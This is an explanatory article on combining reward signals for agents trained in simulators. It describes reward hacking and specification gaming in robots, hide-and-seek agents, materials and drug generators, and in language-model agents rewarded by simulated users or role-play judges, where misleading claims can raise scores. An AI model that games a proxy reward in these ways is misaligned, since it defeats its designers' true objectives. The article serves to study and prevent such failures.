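# Combining several reward signals for agents trained in simulated worlds, and the risk of optimising a proxy

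## Agents, simulators and reward signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. A number called the reward scores the result of each action, and over many attempts training shifts the agent towards behaviour that collects more reward. Early attempts are mostly bad and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often run them inside a simulator, a program that computes what would follow from each action in some part of the real world. A simulator can report many quantities at once. For a walking robot, these might be its speed and the energy it used. For an epidemic, they might be the number of people infected and the income lost to a lockdown. Standard training methods need a single number, so someone has to choose which quantities count and how to combine them. Training will then raise the combined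 number, whether or not it matches what that person wanted.

### States, actions and return

*Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Bista (2026), uses a running example of drones that act as flying mobile-phone masts. The state describes the situation at one moment: where the drones and users are, how full the batteries are and how heavy the traffic is. An action is something a drone can do next, such as move, hover, allot bandwidth or go to recharge. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, or gives a probability to each possible action. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network. After every action, the simulator returns a new state and a reward. An episode is one run, which ends when a battery is flat or the mission is over.

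The agent's aim is to collect a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a drone with a low battery can hover over a crowd and earn 10 points a step for three steps before its battery dies, or it can fly off to charge, earning nothing for three steps and then 10 points a step for ten. At $\gamma = 0.9$, hovering returns 27.1 and charging returns 47.5, so charging is better. At $\gamma = 0.5$, hovering returns 17.5 and charging returns 2.5, so the best policy lets the battery die. Choosing the discount factor therefore sets priorities even before the designer decides how to weight different reward signals.

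Many algorithms work by estimating values. The value of a state, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it, is the reward that the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. Others adjust the policy directly, and these show most plainly what training does. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, give the basic formula for episodes that end in a single score $R(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the record of the whole episode and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters:

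$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

The method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, scores each one, and adjusts the parameters by a step of size $\alpha$ so that the actions in high-scoring episodes become more probable. It then repeats the process with a new batch. Xi and colleagues used a steadier variant of this method, with eight attempts per task, to train a language model of 3 billion parameters. The model's average score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 15.3 to 87.9.

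The score $R(\tau)$ enters the formula only as a multiplier. Nothing else in the update represents what the designers wanted, so training reinforces any behaviour the policy finds that raises $R(\tau)$.

### From several signals to one number

A reward signal is one number that the simulator, or a separate scorer, outputs about the agent's behaviour. The reward vector is the list of these numbers for one step or episode. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) writes it as a function $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ that yields $m$ numbers, so the return is also a list of $m$ totals. A list gives no overall ranking. If one drone policy serves users better and another saves more energy, neither is better overall until someone decides how much service a unit of energy is worth.

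The combination rule makes that decision. It is the function that turns the reward vector into the single number for training, and the usual choice is a weighted sum, which multiplies each signal by a fixed weight and adds the results. Bista's drones have four signals, for quality of service ($q$), energy use ($e$), collisions ($n$) and broken constraints ($b$), and the last three count against the total:

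$$r = w_1 q - (w_2 e + w_3 n + w_4 b)$$

The drones waste energy if the weight on service is too high, and they save their batteries while users go without if the weight on energy is too high. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the weights as the preferences of a particular person. Two people who face the same trade-off between travel time and safety can weight them differently, in which case different policies are best for them, and no fact about the simulator determines whose weights are right.

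The true objective is what the designers want, which for the drones might be that people in the area can make a call when they need one. No simulator measures that directly, so training optimises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the true objective. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) gives an example. The experimenters trained a language model on conversations with simulated users, and a second language model scored each reply as if it were the user giving feedback. The score was a proxy for the true objective, which was the intended behaviour, including safety. The two may diverge more for some users than for others, since a harmful trick may work on only some of them.

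*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) states Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". In reinforcement learning, this problem takes the form of reward hacking, where behaviour scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true objective.

It also helps to know how far training has moved a policy from where it began. The base policy is the trusted or initial policy that serves as the point of comparison; for Xi and colleagues it was the language model before any training in the simulators. The common measure of distance is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

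$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the base policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the trained policy chooses the first with probability 0.9. The divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is then $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two policies were identical. Swapping the policies in the formula gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A large divergence means that behaviour has changed a lot, whether for better or worse.

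### What simulators compute

A physical simulator such as MuJoCo or Gazebo takes the positions and speeds of a robot's parts and the forces from its motors, and uses explicit mechanics to compute where everything will be a moment later. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes these programs as valuable because a robot can practise in them without the costs and risks of real trials. Typical signals for a walking robot are how closely it holds a target forward speed and how much torque its motors exert. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) sorts such signals into those that measure the task and those that keep the movement stable or economical. The first group are primary signals, for the main goal, and the second are auxiliary signals, for desirable extras.

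Biological simulators use equations for living systems instead of mechanics. A model of a person with diabetes tracks how meals and insulin doses change blood glucose through the day. It might output the share of the day that glucose spent in a healthy range and the cost of the treatment. An epidemic model tracks how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered.

In a social simulator, the world consists largely of other actors, which may follow programmed rules or be language models themselves. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model in six such settings, including haggling over a price, agreeing the terms of a job and scheduling a meeting. In each, the agent represents a person, its principal, against a counterpart with other interests. Natural reward signals are whether the parties reached an agreement,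 how much the principal gained from it, and whether the agent kept private information private. The number of agreements alone would be a poor guide, because it would include deals on bad terms. Hua and colleagues found that leading general-purpose models often gave up a contested position after slight resistance.

Economic simulators track money, goods and prices. *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulated city, built on a video-game engine, where language-model agents bid for delivery orders, invest in scooters and share jobs while prices fluctuate. The obvious reward signal is profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, both since superseded, earned the most, but they also overbid on low-value orders and spent all their money on scooters they never rode. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned less and behaved more steadily. Which agent did best depends on whether the reward vector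 includes steadiness of income as well as profit. SimWorld is also an example of how the four kinds of simulator overlap, since it combines gravity, traffic manners and a market in one program.

Developers can also learn a simulator from data instead of writing its rules. The result is a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained such models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with computer terminals, web pages, Android phones and four other kinds of software environment. Given a description of the environment $c$, the observations $o$ and the actions $a$ so far, the model produces

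$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

Trainers can have the simulator produce rare events, such as a disk filling up halfway through an installation. The simulator's own developers report that agents gained more from training with it than from training in real environments alone. Their result concerns software, where a text prediction can come close to what a real system would do. Text cannot stand in as closely for a patient or a market.

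### Several signals, or several simulators

A walking robot receives its speed and torque signals from the same movements in the same episode. One policy can instead train in several simulators, each with its own reward, such as a shop, then a household, then a negotiation. Papers do not name these two cases consistently. Munn and colleagues use "multi-objective" only for several reward terms within one task and call the rest "multi-task", whereas *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) applies "multi-objective" to a single policy that must do well across many tasks with different reward functions. The two cases are hardest to distinguish when only the reward changes. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) notes that robot locomotion tasks may share a body and a terrain and differ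 only in the goal to reach.

The usual target for training across $k$ simulators is the plain average of the returns, which *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) writes as

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\theta)$$

Training one policy in several simulators resembles training it on a weighted sum of reward signals. In both cases, a change to the network that helps one reward can hurt another, but the conflict has a different origin. With a weighted sum, the rewards can conflict within a single step. For example, when a robot pushes harder to go faster, torque rises in the same step, and a larger network won't remove that trade-off. A policy that trains in several simulators can receive a label for the one it is in, and can learn to act one way in a shop and another in a household. The remaining conflict comes largely from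 sharing one set of parameters, and separate policies would end it.

Experiments on such training give mixed results. When Xi and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model in the simulated shop alone, its score in ALFWorld, a simulated household, rose from 13.2 to 23.1. Training in BabyAI, a grid world, cut the household score to 4.5. When they trained the model in one environment after another, it lost little of what it had learned earlier. *CARE-RL* (2026) measured a clearer loss in training on three kinds of text task. Instruction-following rose from 28.7 to 38.6 in its own stage of training, then fell to 36.7 after stages on chat and mathematics, losing about a fifth of the gain. Order also mattered in *When Domains Interact* (2026), where models trained on mathematics before science consistently beat those trained in the reverse order.

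Hua and colleagues found that training on one negotiation game improved performance on others with a similar structure, but training on structurally isolated games did not improve performance on other games. Their single model for all six settings reached an average utility of 0.627, against 0.619 for GPT-5.1. That average combines the settings with equal weights and does not show how the model did in any one of them.

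### Three sources of error

When a trained policy disappoints, the fault may lie in any of three places, and each calls for a different repair.

The simulator can be wrong about the world. Bista lists such bugs for the drones, including a program that assigns one user to several drones at once and a radio model that rewards placements no real drone could hold. Training searches for whatever earns reward, so it tends to find these flaws, sometimes before the programmers do. The problem is harder to see in learned world models, which can predict the next step well and still drift over a long run. A planner can settle on exactly the action sequences that the model gets wrong. The remedy is to improve the simulator or rely less on the parts nobody has checked against reality.

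A reward signal can fail to measure the goal even in a perfect simulator. If the service signal for the drones is average data rate, it is a poor measure of whether an ambulance crew could connect. Changing the signal's weight does not add the missing information, so the designers need a different measurement.

The way the signals are combined can set the wrong priorities. Even if every signal is accurate and relevant, the policy may gain a little on one by losing more on another than anyone would have accepted. In that case the designers can keep the simulator and the signals, but must change the weights or the rule for combining them.

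The same symptom can have any of these three causes. In a worked example with invented figures, Bista compares a company network's existing controller with a trained one. The trained policy raises the reward from 14.2 to 18.7, but the 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5 per cent exceed, also rises, from 19.5 to 31.8 milliseconds. The weight on delay may be too small, which is Bista's diagnosis. However, the delay signal might be an average that hides the slow tail, or the simulated queues might carry over from one episode to the next when they should start empty. Longer training would not fix any of these problems and could well make each of them worse.

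An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the simulator, the reward signals and their weights are all sound. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people intended, from goal misgeneralisation, where the agent learns a goal that coincided with the right one during training. Its example is a game-playing agent that should have learned to collect a coin but instead learned to run to the end of the level. The two coincided during training, so no reward signal could have distinguished between the two goals.

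## Choosing signals in physical and biological simulators

No simulator can measure whether a robot "walks where you tell it and stays upright", so designers have to use quantities that a program can compute, and every substitute leaves something out. When an agent exploits the gap, designers need to know whether to repair the signal or the simulator. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems. The usual repair is to change what earns reward if the scoring rules reward the wrong thing, or to change the environment if the rules are reasonable but the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the constraints define the task together.

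### A reward for a walking robot

A typical reward for a walking robot is a weighted sum of four signals, for speed, energy use, smoothness and falls:

$$r_t = w_1 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - w_2\sum_j |\tau_j\,\dot q_j| - w_3\,\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2 - w_4 f_t$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is the robot's target velocity and $\mathbf{v}$ is its actual velocity. Each joint $j$ turns at a rate $\dot q_j$ under a torque $\tau_j$. The list $a_t$ holds the motor commands at step $t$, and $f_t$ is 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 otherwise.

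The speed term equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows, with $\sigma$ setting the tolerance. At $\sigma = 0.5$ metres per second, an error of 0.2 gives 0.85 and an error of 1 gives about 0.02. Because the term never exceeds 1, the robot gains nothing by running faster than the command. On its own, the term does not penalise lunging or stamping.

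The energy term adds up mechanical power, which is torque times speed of rotation. It discourages wasted effort, but a joint that holds a heavy load without turning incurs no penalty, even though a real motor would draw current and heat up. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty by locking its joints in a strained posture. Some designers penalise squared torque instead, which also counts static loads.

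The smoothness term penalises changes in the motor commands from one step to the next. It matters most for transfer to a real machine, because a simulated motor may follow commands that jump back and forth at every step, while the same commands would damage a real gearbox. Standing still incurs almost no penalty from this term or the energy term, so the weight on speed has to be large enough that walking earns more total reward.

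Simulators commonly define a fall as the torso dropping below a threshold height, and they end the episode when this happens. Ending the episode can matter more than the penalty for falling. Suppose that early in training a robot earns 0.1 a step for tracking and loses 0.3 a step to the energy and smoothness terms, and that a fall loses it another 20. Ignoring discounting, staying up for 500 steps returns −100, while falling at step 10 returns −22, so training would teach the robot to fall. To prevent this, designers often add a small bonus for every step spent upright, or keep the penalties low until the robot can walk.

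The height rule can also be the only signal that requires an agent to walk upright. Batra and colleagues (2024), in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, removed the rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible. They sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that values near zero were impossible. The simulated humanoid fell over at once and learned to glide along on its hips, with its torso, hands and feet in the air. None of the remaining measures required it to walk upright. Nothing in the account suggests that the physics was wrong.

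### Proxies outside the reward

Designers also use measurements to decide when to make training harder and whether the result is any good, and these measurements can fail in the same way as a reward. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) followed one simulated humanoid through four stages and about 13,500 rounds of training, and recorded cases where the measurements looked good but the behaviour was bad. The study used one training seed and no physical robot, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

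Two of the failures were in the reward. When the command was to stand still, the robot crept forward. The speed term is flat at its peak, so a small drift $v$ costs only about

$$1 - e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} \approx \frac{v^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If creeping makes balance easier by an amount proportional to speed, the benefit outweighs the penalty when $v$ is small enough. With an invented benefit of $0.5v$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the best speed is about 0.06 metres per second instead of zero. To correct this, Bora added a second penalty, proportional to $|v|$ and active only when the command was zero. Standing still then scores higher than drifting slowly, as long as this penalty per unit of speed is larger than the benefit. With a weight of 1.5 on the new term, the measured drift was 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second.

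The other reward failure came from a missing term. For training on rough ground, Bora dropped the penalty on twisting the waist, following a configuration for a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit for every step of every test. The problem was not visible in the training logs, where the flawed policy had a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fewer falls (2.8 per cent of cases against 5.3 per cent). Bora's rule is that every joint the policy controls needs a term in the reward, and the final version gives the waist a target angle to follow.

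A curriculum raises the difficulty in stages, and a gate decides when the robot is ready for the next one. Bora's gate for lifting a leg required the tracking error, averaged over all joints and the whole motion, to stay below 0.25 radians. If one joint out of $n$ misses its target by $e^*$ for a fraction $\rho$ of the motion, and all other errors are at most $\epsilon$, the average satisfies

$$\bar e \le \frac{\rho\, e^*}{n} + \epsilon$$

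The lifting hip missed its target by 1.03 radians, or 59 degrees. Because this error affected one joint in ten for about 30 per cent of the motion, it added only 0.03 to the average. The gate raised the difficulty seven times in a row while the robot was keeping both feet on the ground. Bora replaced the average with the largest error on any moving joint and added a direct check that the lifted foot carries less than 1 newton. The study also recommends logging each time the gate blocks an increase, because a gate that never does so gives no information about skill.

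Evaluation statistics were misleading even without any optimisation. In one test, all the simulated robots started together and were pushed at the same moment, so every robot was at the same point in its stride. A sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88 per cent of them, while a push of 2.0 from the same side knocked over only 50 per cent. Adding more robots would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error. When Bora pushed each robot at a random moment, falls while walking rose with the size of the push, from 3 per cent at 0.5 to 47 per cent at 2.0. A second statistic, for foot height, was 61 to 69 per cent of its target during training, but the robot never lifted its foot when Bora switched off the random variation that training adds to each action. The variation had been tipping the foot onto its toe while it still bore the robot's weight.

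The simulated physics was sound, but the reference motion, a hand-written example of the leg lift for the policy to imitate, was impossible. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass lay 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, so any robot that copied the pose would topple. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none produced a one-legged stance. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass to within 0.02 metres of the foot, and feeding the corrected motion straight to the joints then kept the other foot off the ground throughout.

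### Errors and gaps in the simulated world

In other cases the reward specifies the right goal, but the agent achieves it in a way that is impossible in the real world. Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine, among movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden and seekers for finding them. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first version of the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards for ever behind it. The researchers fixed both the environment and the reward by enclosing the space and adding a penalty for leaving it.

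The teams then developed the kind of strategy the researchers wanted. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb over walls. With more training, both sides found faults in the physics. The program let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't on the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and surfed them to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the game. Surfing seekers did find the hiders, so no adjustment to the reward for finding them would have removed the flaw.

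Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had the same trouble in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, without using reinforcement learning. A language model wrote and rewrote programs that arrange solar panels in a 20-by-20-metre space above a flat roof, and a search kept building on the highest-scoring versions. The score was the energy the panels would collect in Boston on one day, 21 June, calculated by a simulator that traced the sun's rays every six minutes.

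The first search produced designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, with panels that hung in mid-air. The optics code correctly let light pass under a floating panel, but the model did not represent weight or support. The added constraint starts from the panels that touch the ground, follows shared corners from panel to panel, and penalises the design if any panel cannot be reached. The next search exploited a real error in the optics code. It stacked overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across, so close together that rounding errors made the ray-tracer miss solid surfaces. Light generated power in one panel, which cast no shadow, and then generated power again in the panel below.

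Brenner and colleagues turned their response into a loop:

1. The search proposes designs.
2. The simulator scores them.
3. A coding agent and a human expert look for designs that violate physics.
4. The coding agent patches the simulator or adds a constraint.
5. The search starts again.

The remaining gains were modest. Brenner and colleagues compared their designs with an open cube that people had designed in 2012. The best repaired design with the same panel area collected 2.9 per cent more energy than the cube, and a design with 40 per cent less panel area collected 88.8 per cent as much. Allowing up to 20 times the area of the roof space brought no further improvement. That last design tilted its partitions by 19 degrees, the sun's angle from the vertical at noon on the one day that was scored. The researchers chose a single day for illustration, but a score from one date cannot show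 whether the tilt works well all year. The loop would not catch this problem, because its inspectors look for violations of physics, and the tilted partitions are physically valid.

### New materials

In materials science, the simulator is often a neural network that imitates slower quantum-mechanical calculations. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, used one to train a generator that proposes crystals. The goal was stable compounds that nobody had recorded before. Stability is relative to known competitors: for each mix of elements, the convex hull marks the lowest energy that known materials can reach, alone or in combination. The energy above the hull, $E_{\text{hull}}$, measures how far a proposed crystal lies from that mark. At zero, no known alternative is more stable. The final reward was

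$$r = r_{\text{pen}} + c_{\text{occ}}\,[\,r_{\text{stab}} + r_{\text{creat}} - r_{\text{pen}}\,] + 0.4\,r_{\text{mmd}}, \qquad r_{\text{stab}} = -\operatorname{clip}(E_{\text{hull}}, 0, 1)$$

The stability term is 0 at the hull and falls to −1 for unstable crystals. $r_{\text{creat}}$ gives a crystal up to 1 point for being new and different from the rest of the batch, and $r_{\text{mmd}}$ rewards it for keeping the batch chemically varied. The factor $c_{\text{occ}}$ drops from 1 towards 0 when the generator repeats a composition, which pulls the reward down towards the penalty level $r_{\text{pen}} = -1$. Prakash and colleagues added each of these components after the generator exploited an earlier version of the reward.

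Originally the stability term had no cap, so a crystal scored higher the further it lay below the hull. The generator converged on a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions, for which the neural network predicted energies that were far too low. The error came from the simulator, but it looked larger because few competitors were known for those compositions.

Capping the term at the hull removed that incentive, but the generator drifted towards mixes of elements with few recorded competitors, where it is easy to match the most stable ones. The researchers then withheld the stability judgement wherever the hull had fewer than 12 nearby reference materials, so crystals in those regions were neither rewarded nor penalised for stability. However, training compared each crystal with others in its group, which gave these crystals an advantage over any that were penalised. The share of crystals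 in sparse regions rose from 19 to 58 per cent, almost entirely through single elements in new packings, such as magnesium in a face-centred cubic arrangement. The energy estimates for these crystals could still be correct. The fault was in the reward signals, under which a repacked metal counted as stable and new because it had few competitors and matched no recorded structure, even though it was not a new compound.

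A public benchmark had the same weakness. It measures the share of 2,500 generated crystals that are near-stable, unique and novel, and this run scored 37.6 per cent, against 13.4 per cent before training. Single elements made up 53.5 per cent of the successes, so only about 17 per cent of the generated crystals were successful compounds. To prevent this, Prakash and colleagues gave every single-element crystal the penalty reward. The score then reached 45.5 per cent, and only 4 of the 1,138 successes were single elements. Picking the best 2,500 of nearly 48,000 crystals from the untrained generator gave 7.7 per cent, so heavier sampling does not explain the gain. Training also lowered the share of crystals that passed basic structural checks from 94.1 to 69.8 per cent, a drop that the benchmark score does not show.

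Prakash and colleagues warn that the improvement is partly circular because their reward and the benchmark share components. Both reward novelty and uniqueness. When the researchers removed that term from the reward, the score was still 39.3 per cent, which kept about 80 per cent of the full gain. The neural network that supplied the reward is also one of three used to assess stability in the benchmark, and the reward and benchmark use the same reference materials. As an independent check, the researchers used density functional theory, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation that was not part of any version of the reward. It confirmed 63 of 67 stability claims in well-documented regions, including 20 of 22 for the final generator. In sparse regions it agreed about the energies but could not establish whether a crystal was stable, because its own hull lacked the same competitors. Nearly a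 quarter of the final successes lie in those regions and remain candidates.

### Predicted properties of drugs

The goal in drug design is a molecule that acts on a chosen protein, is safe to take and is practical to make. Nobody can measure these properties in a molecule that does not exist yet, so the reward has to rely on predictions of all three. Estimates of binding strength usually come from a docking program, which fits the molecule into a model of the protein, or from a classifier trained on molecules that laboratories have already tested. Drug-likeness is usually measured by QED, a score between 0 and 1 for resemblance to successful oral drugs. A synthetic accessibility score rates how hard the molecule is to make, from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard).

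Yadunandan and Ghosh (2025), in *ReACT-Drug*, add these signals up, with an extra one for novelty:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{affinity}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{QED}} - 0.1\,R_{\text{SA}} + 0.35\,R_{\text{novelty}}$$

If QED enters the sum unscaled, it can change the reward by at most 0.1. The generated molecules averaged a QED of 0.307 across six target proteins, which Yadunandan and Ghosh attribute to the trade-off between binding and drug-likeness. The weights they chose determined how the policy balanced the two. Guo and Liu (2025), in *Bridging the phenotype-target gap for molecular generation via multi-objective reinforcement learning*, instead multiply the docking score by QED and give no reward to molecules with a QED below 0.34. That threshold is the average for compounds that an earlier study classed as unattractive or too complex, and Yadunandan and Ghosh's molecules average below it for five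 of the six proteins. Guo and Liu's averages range from 0.675 to 0.764. The two teams used different generators and docking programs, so the reward alone may not account for the difference.

Designers can also add signals to counter known exploits. Guo and Liu include a term that keeps the policy close to a generator trained on real molecules, to discourage unrealistic ones that score well. Gummesson Svensson, Engkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Mini-Batch Selection in Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Chemical Exploration*, combine classifiers for three proteins with QED, molecular weight and structural limits. In some of their runs, the reward drops to zero once the generator has produced a set number of molecules with the same core structure. They count a molecule as a success if its QED and predicted activity both exceed 0.5, so their success measure reuses signals from the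 reward and would not reveal a flaw in the classifier. Drug-likeness measures can mislead even without an exploit. Shakeri, de Souza Santos and Far (2026), in *Fairness Definitions and Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drug Discovery*, warn that such measures can steer the search away from useful families of molecules that score poorly.

Renz and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment to test whether generators exploit errors in the classifiers. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced it and reached a different conclusion. The experiment splits a set of laboratory-tested molecules into two halves and trains three classifiers of the same type to predict activity. One classifier supplies the reward. A control classifier learns from the same half as the reward classifier but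 with a different random seed, and a second control learns from the other half. If the generator finds molecules with features that cause activity, all three scores should rise together.

The reward score climbed while the control scores levelled off far below it and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one classifier or of the data it was trained on. They advised stopping the search when the control scores stop rising.

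Langevin and colleagues objected that nobody had checked whether the classifiers agreed before the search began. They set aside a tenth of the molecules and found large disagreements there too. For the protein EGFR, the molecules that the reward classifier rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the classifier trained on the other half. The data were thin, with 842 molecules for EGFR of which 40 were active. Langevin and colleagues then worked out what control scores $S_{dc}$ to expect at step $t$ of the search if the generated molecules behaved like ordinary ones with the same reward scores $S_{opt}$:

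$$P_t^{\text{expected}}(S_{dc}) = \sum_{s} P(S_{dc} \mid S_{opt} = s)\; P_t(S_{opt} = s)$$

The actual control scores never fell below the predicted range. The failure did not appear in two new tasks, where the classifiers agreed much better from the start.

The dispute is about whether the search creates the gap between the scores or the classifiers already disagreed before it began. Stopping early helps only if the search creates the gap; otherwise the remedy is better data or a better classifier. Langevin and colleagues make a good case that prior disagreement is enough to explain the original result, though they concede that this does not rule out exploitation. Their held-out molecules also give little guidance about scores higher than any of them reached, where exploitation would matter most. The control scores are themselves predictions, so neither side's comparison shows whether the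 molecules would work.

Later reviews treat the problem as a continuing risk. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* (2025) lists exploiting spurious correlations among the main difficulties of optimising molecules against a score. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) notes that either reward exploitation or predictor bias could explain a high predicted score, and warns against treating docking and synthesis scores as stronger evidence than they are. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses the term "surrogate misalignment" for the general failure, in which the score does not faithfully reflect the biological aim.

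### Vetting a signal before training

Most of the repairs above came after an agent had found the flaw. Quick tests beforehand would have revealed some of these flaws, but Dharna and colleagues advise designers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

1. Test extreme inputs. Move each quantity to the edge of its range and look at what the signal does there: joints at their stops, panels thinner than the ray-tracer can resolve, crystals far below the hull, molecules unlike any in the training data. A signal that keeps rising at the edge needs a cap, and one that barely changes near its target may need an extra cost. Prakash and colleagues ended up treating any crystal more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom below the hull as an error of the energy model.

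2. Score known bad behaviour. Write short scripts for a robot that stands still, falls at once, creeps forward or twists its waist as far as it will go, and compute the full combined reward for each beside an example of good behaviour. For a crystal generator, submit repacked metals. If a bad example scores as well as the good one, change the reward before training starts. With no term for the waist, Bora's reward had nothing to separate a twisted robot from a straight one, and a script could have shown this in minutes.

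3. Check with a measurement that the reward never uses. This could be a second simulator, the same simulator with a finer time step, a slower calculation or a laboratory test. Compare it with the signal on ordinary examples first, because a later disagreement means little if the two never agreed. List the data and code they share, since a flaw in a shared part will mislead both. Then keep the check out of the reward, because once a policy trains on it, it is no longer independent.

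## Choosing signals in social and economic simulators

A chemist who doubts a predicted crystal energy can check it with a slower, more accurate calculation. No such check exists for trust, fairness or welfare, because people disagree about what those words mean as well as how to measure them. A simulator of people still has to output numbers for them, and whoever defines those numbers takes a side in these disputes, sometimes without noticing.

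Simulated people also respond to the agent, unlike a motor, which obeys the same equations whatever a robot has learned. A simulated worker who faces a new tax may work less, and a persuasive agent can talk a simulated customer into a bad purchase. This matters most when the reward is somebody's approval, because approval is good evidence of good behaviour only as long as the agent has no easier way to get it.

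### Role-play with private goals

SOTOPIA, a role-play environment that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts two characters played by language models into an everyday scene. Each has a profile and a goal that the other cannot see. They take turns to speak or act (a smile or a hug counts as an action). Another language model then reads the conversation and scores each character on seven signals.

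| Signal | Range | A high score means that the character |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | made progress towards the private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | behaved naturally |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | learned something new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | improved the relationship |
| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | gained money or goods |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | revealed no secrets |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | broke no laws or moral rules |

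*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) includes a scored example in which Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy, and persuades him by arguing his case and offering to buy him a bubble tea. Donovan scores 9 for the goal, 3 for the relationship and −1 for material benefit, because he has to pay for the tea.

The overall score is the plain average of the seven, so the ranges act as weights. A character can lose 10 points for leaking a critical secret but only 5 for ruining a friendship. These ranges are a choice, and a therapist and a salesperson would probably have chosen differently. The goal signal also doesn't depend on how the character reached the goal. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim in a negotiation can lead to a better outcome, which means it can earn a higher goal score.

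### Rewards for single utterances

One score at the end of a long conversation gives little indication of which remarks helped. Yu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate how much every utterance contributed. If $G$ is the score for the whole episode $\tau$ and $\mathcal{A}(a_t,\tau)$ is the contribution of utterance $a_t$, between 0 and 1, the utterance receives

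$$r_t = G\cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t,\tau)$$

In a conversation with a goal score of 9, a decisive offer rated 1 earns 9 points and a pleasantry rated 0.2 earns 1.8. The contributions need not add up to 1, so several utterances can earn full credit. The researchers did the same for the relationship and knowledge signals, rescaled each signal to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the three:

$$r_t = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tilde r_{t,\text{goal}} + \tilde r_{t,\text{relationship}} + \tilde r_{t,\text{knowledge}}\right)$$

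These ratings depend on how the conversation ended, so a second network, the reward model, learned to predict them from the conversation so far. The policy was a language model with 7 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate conversations GPT-4o had with itself, then trained on the reward model's predictions, one utterance at a time.

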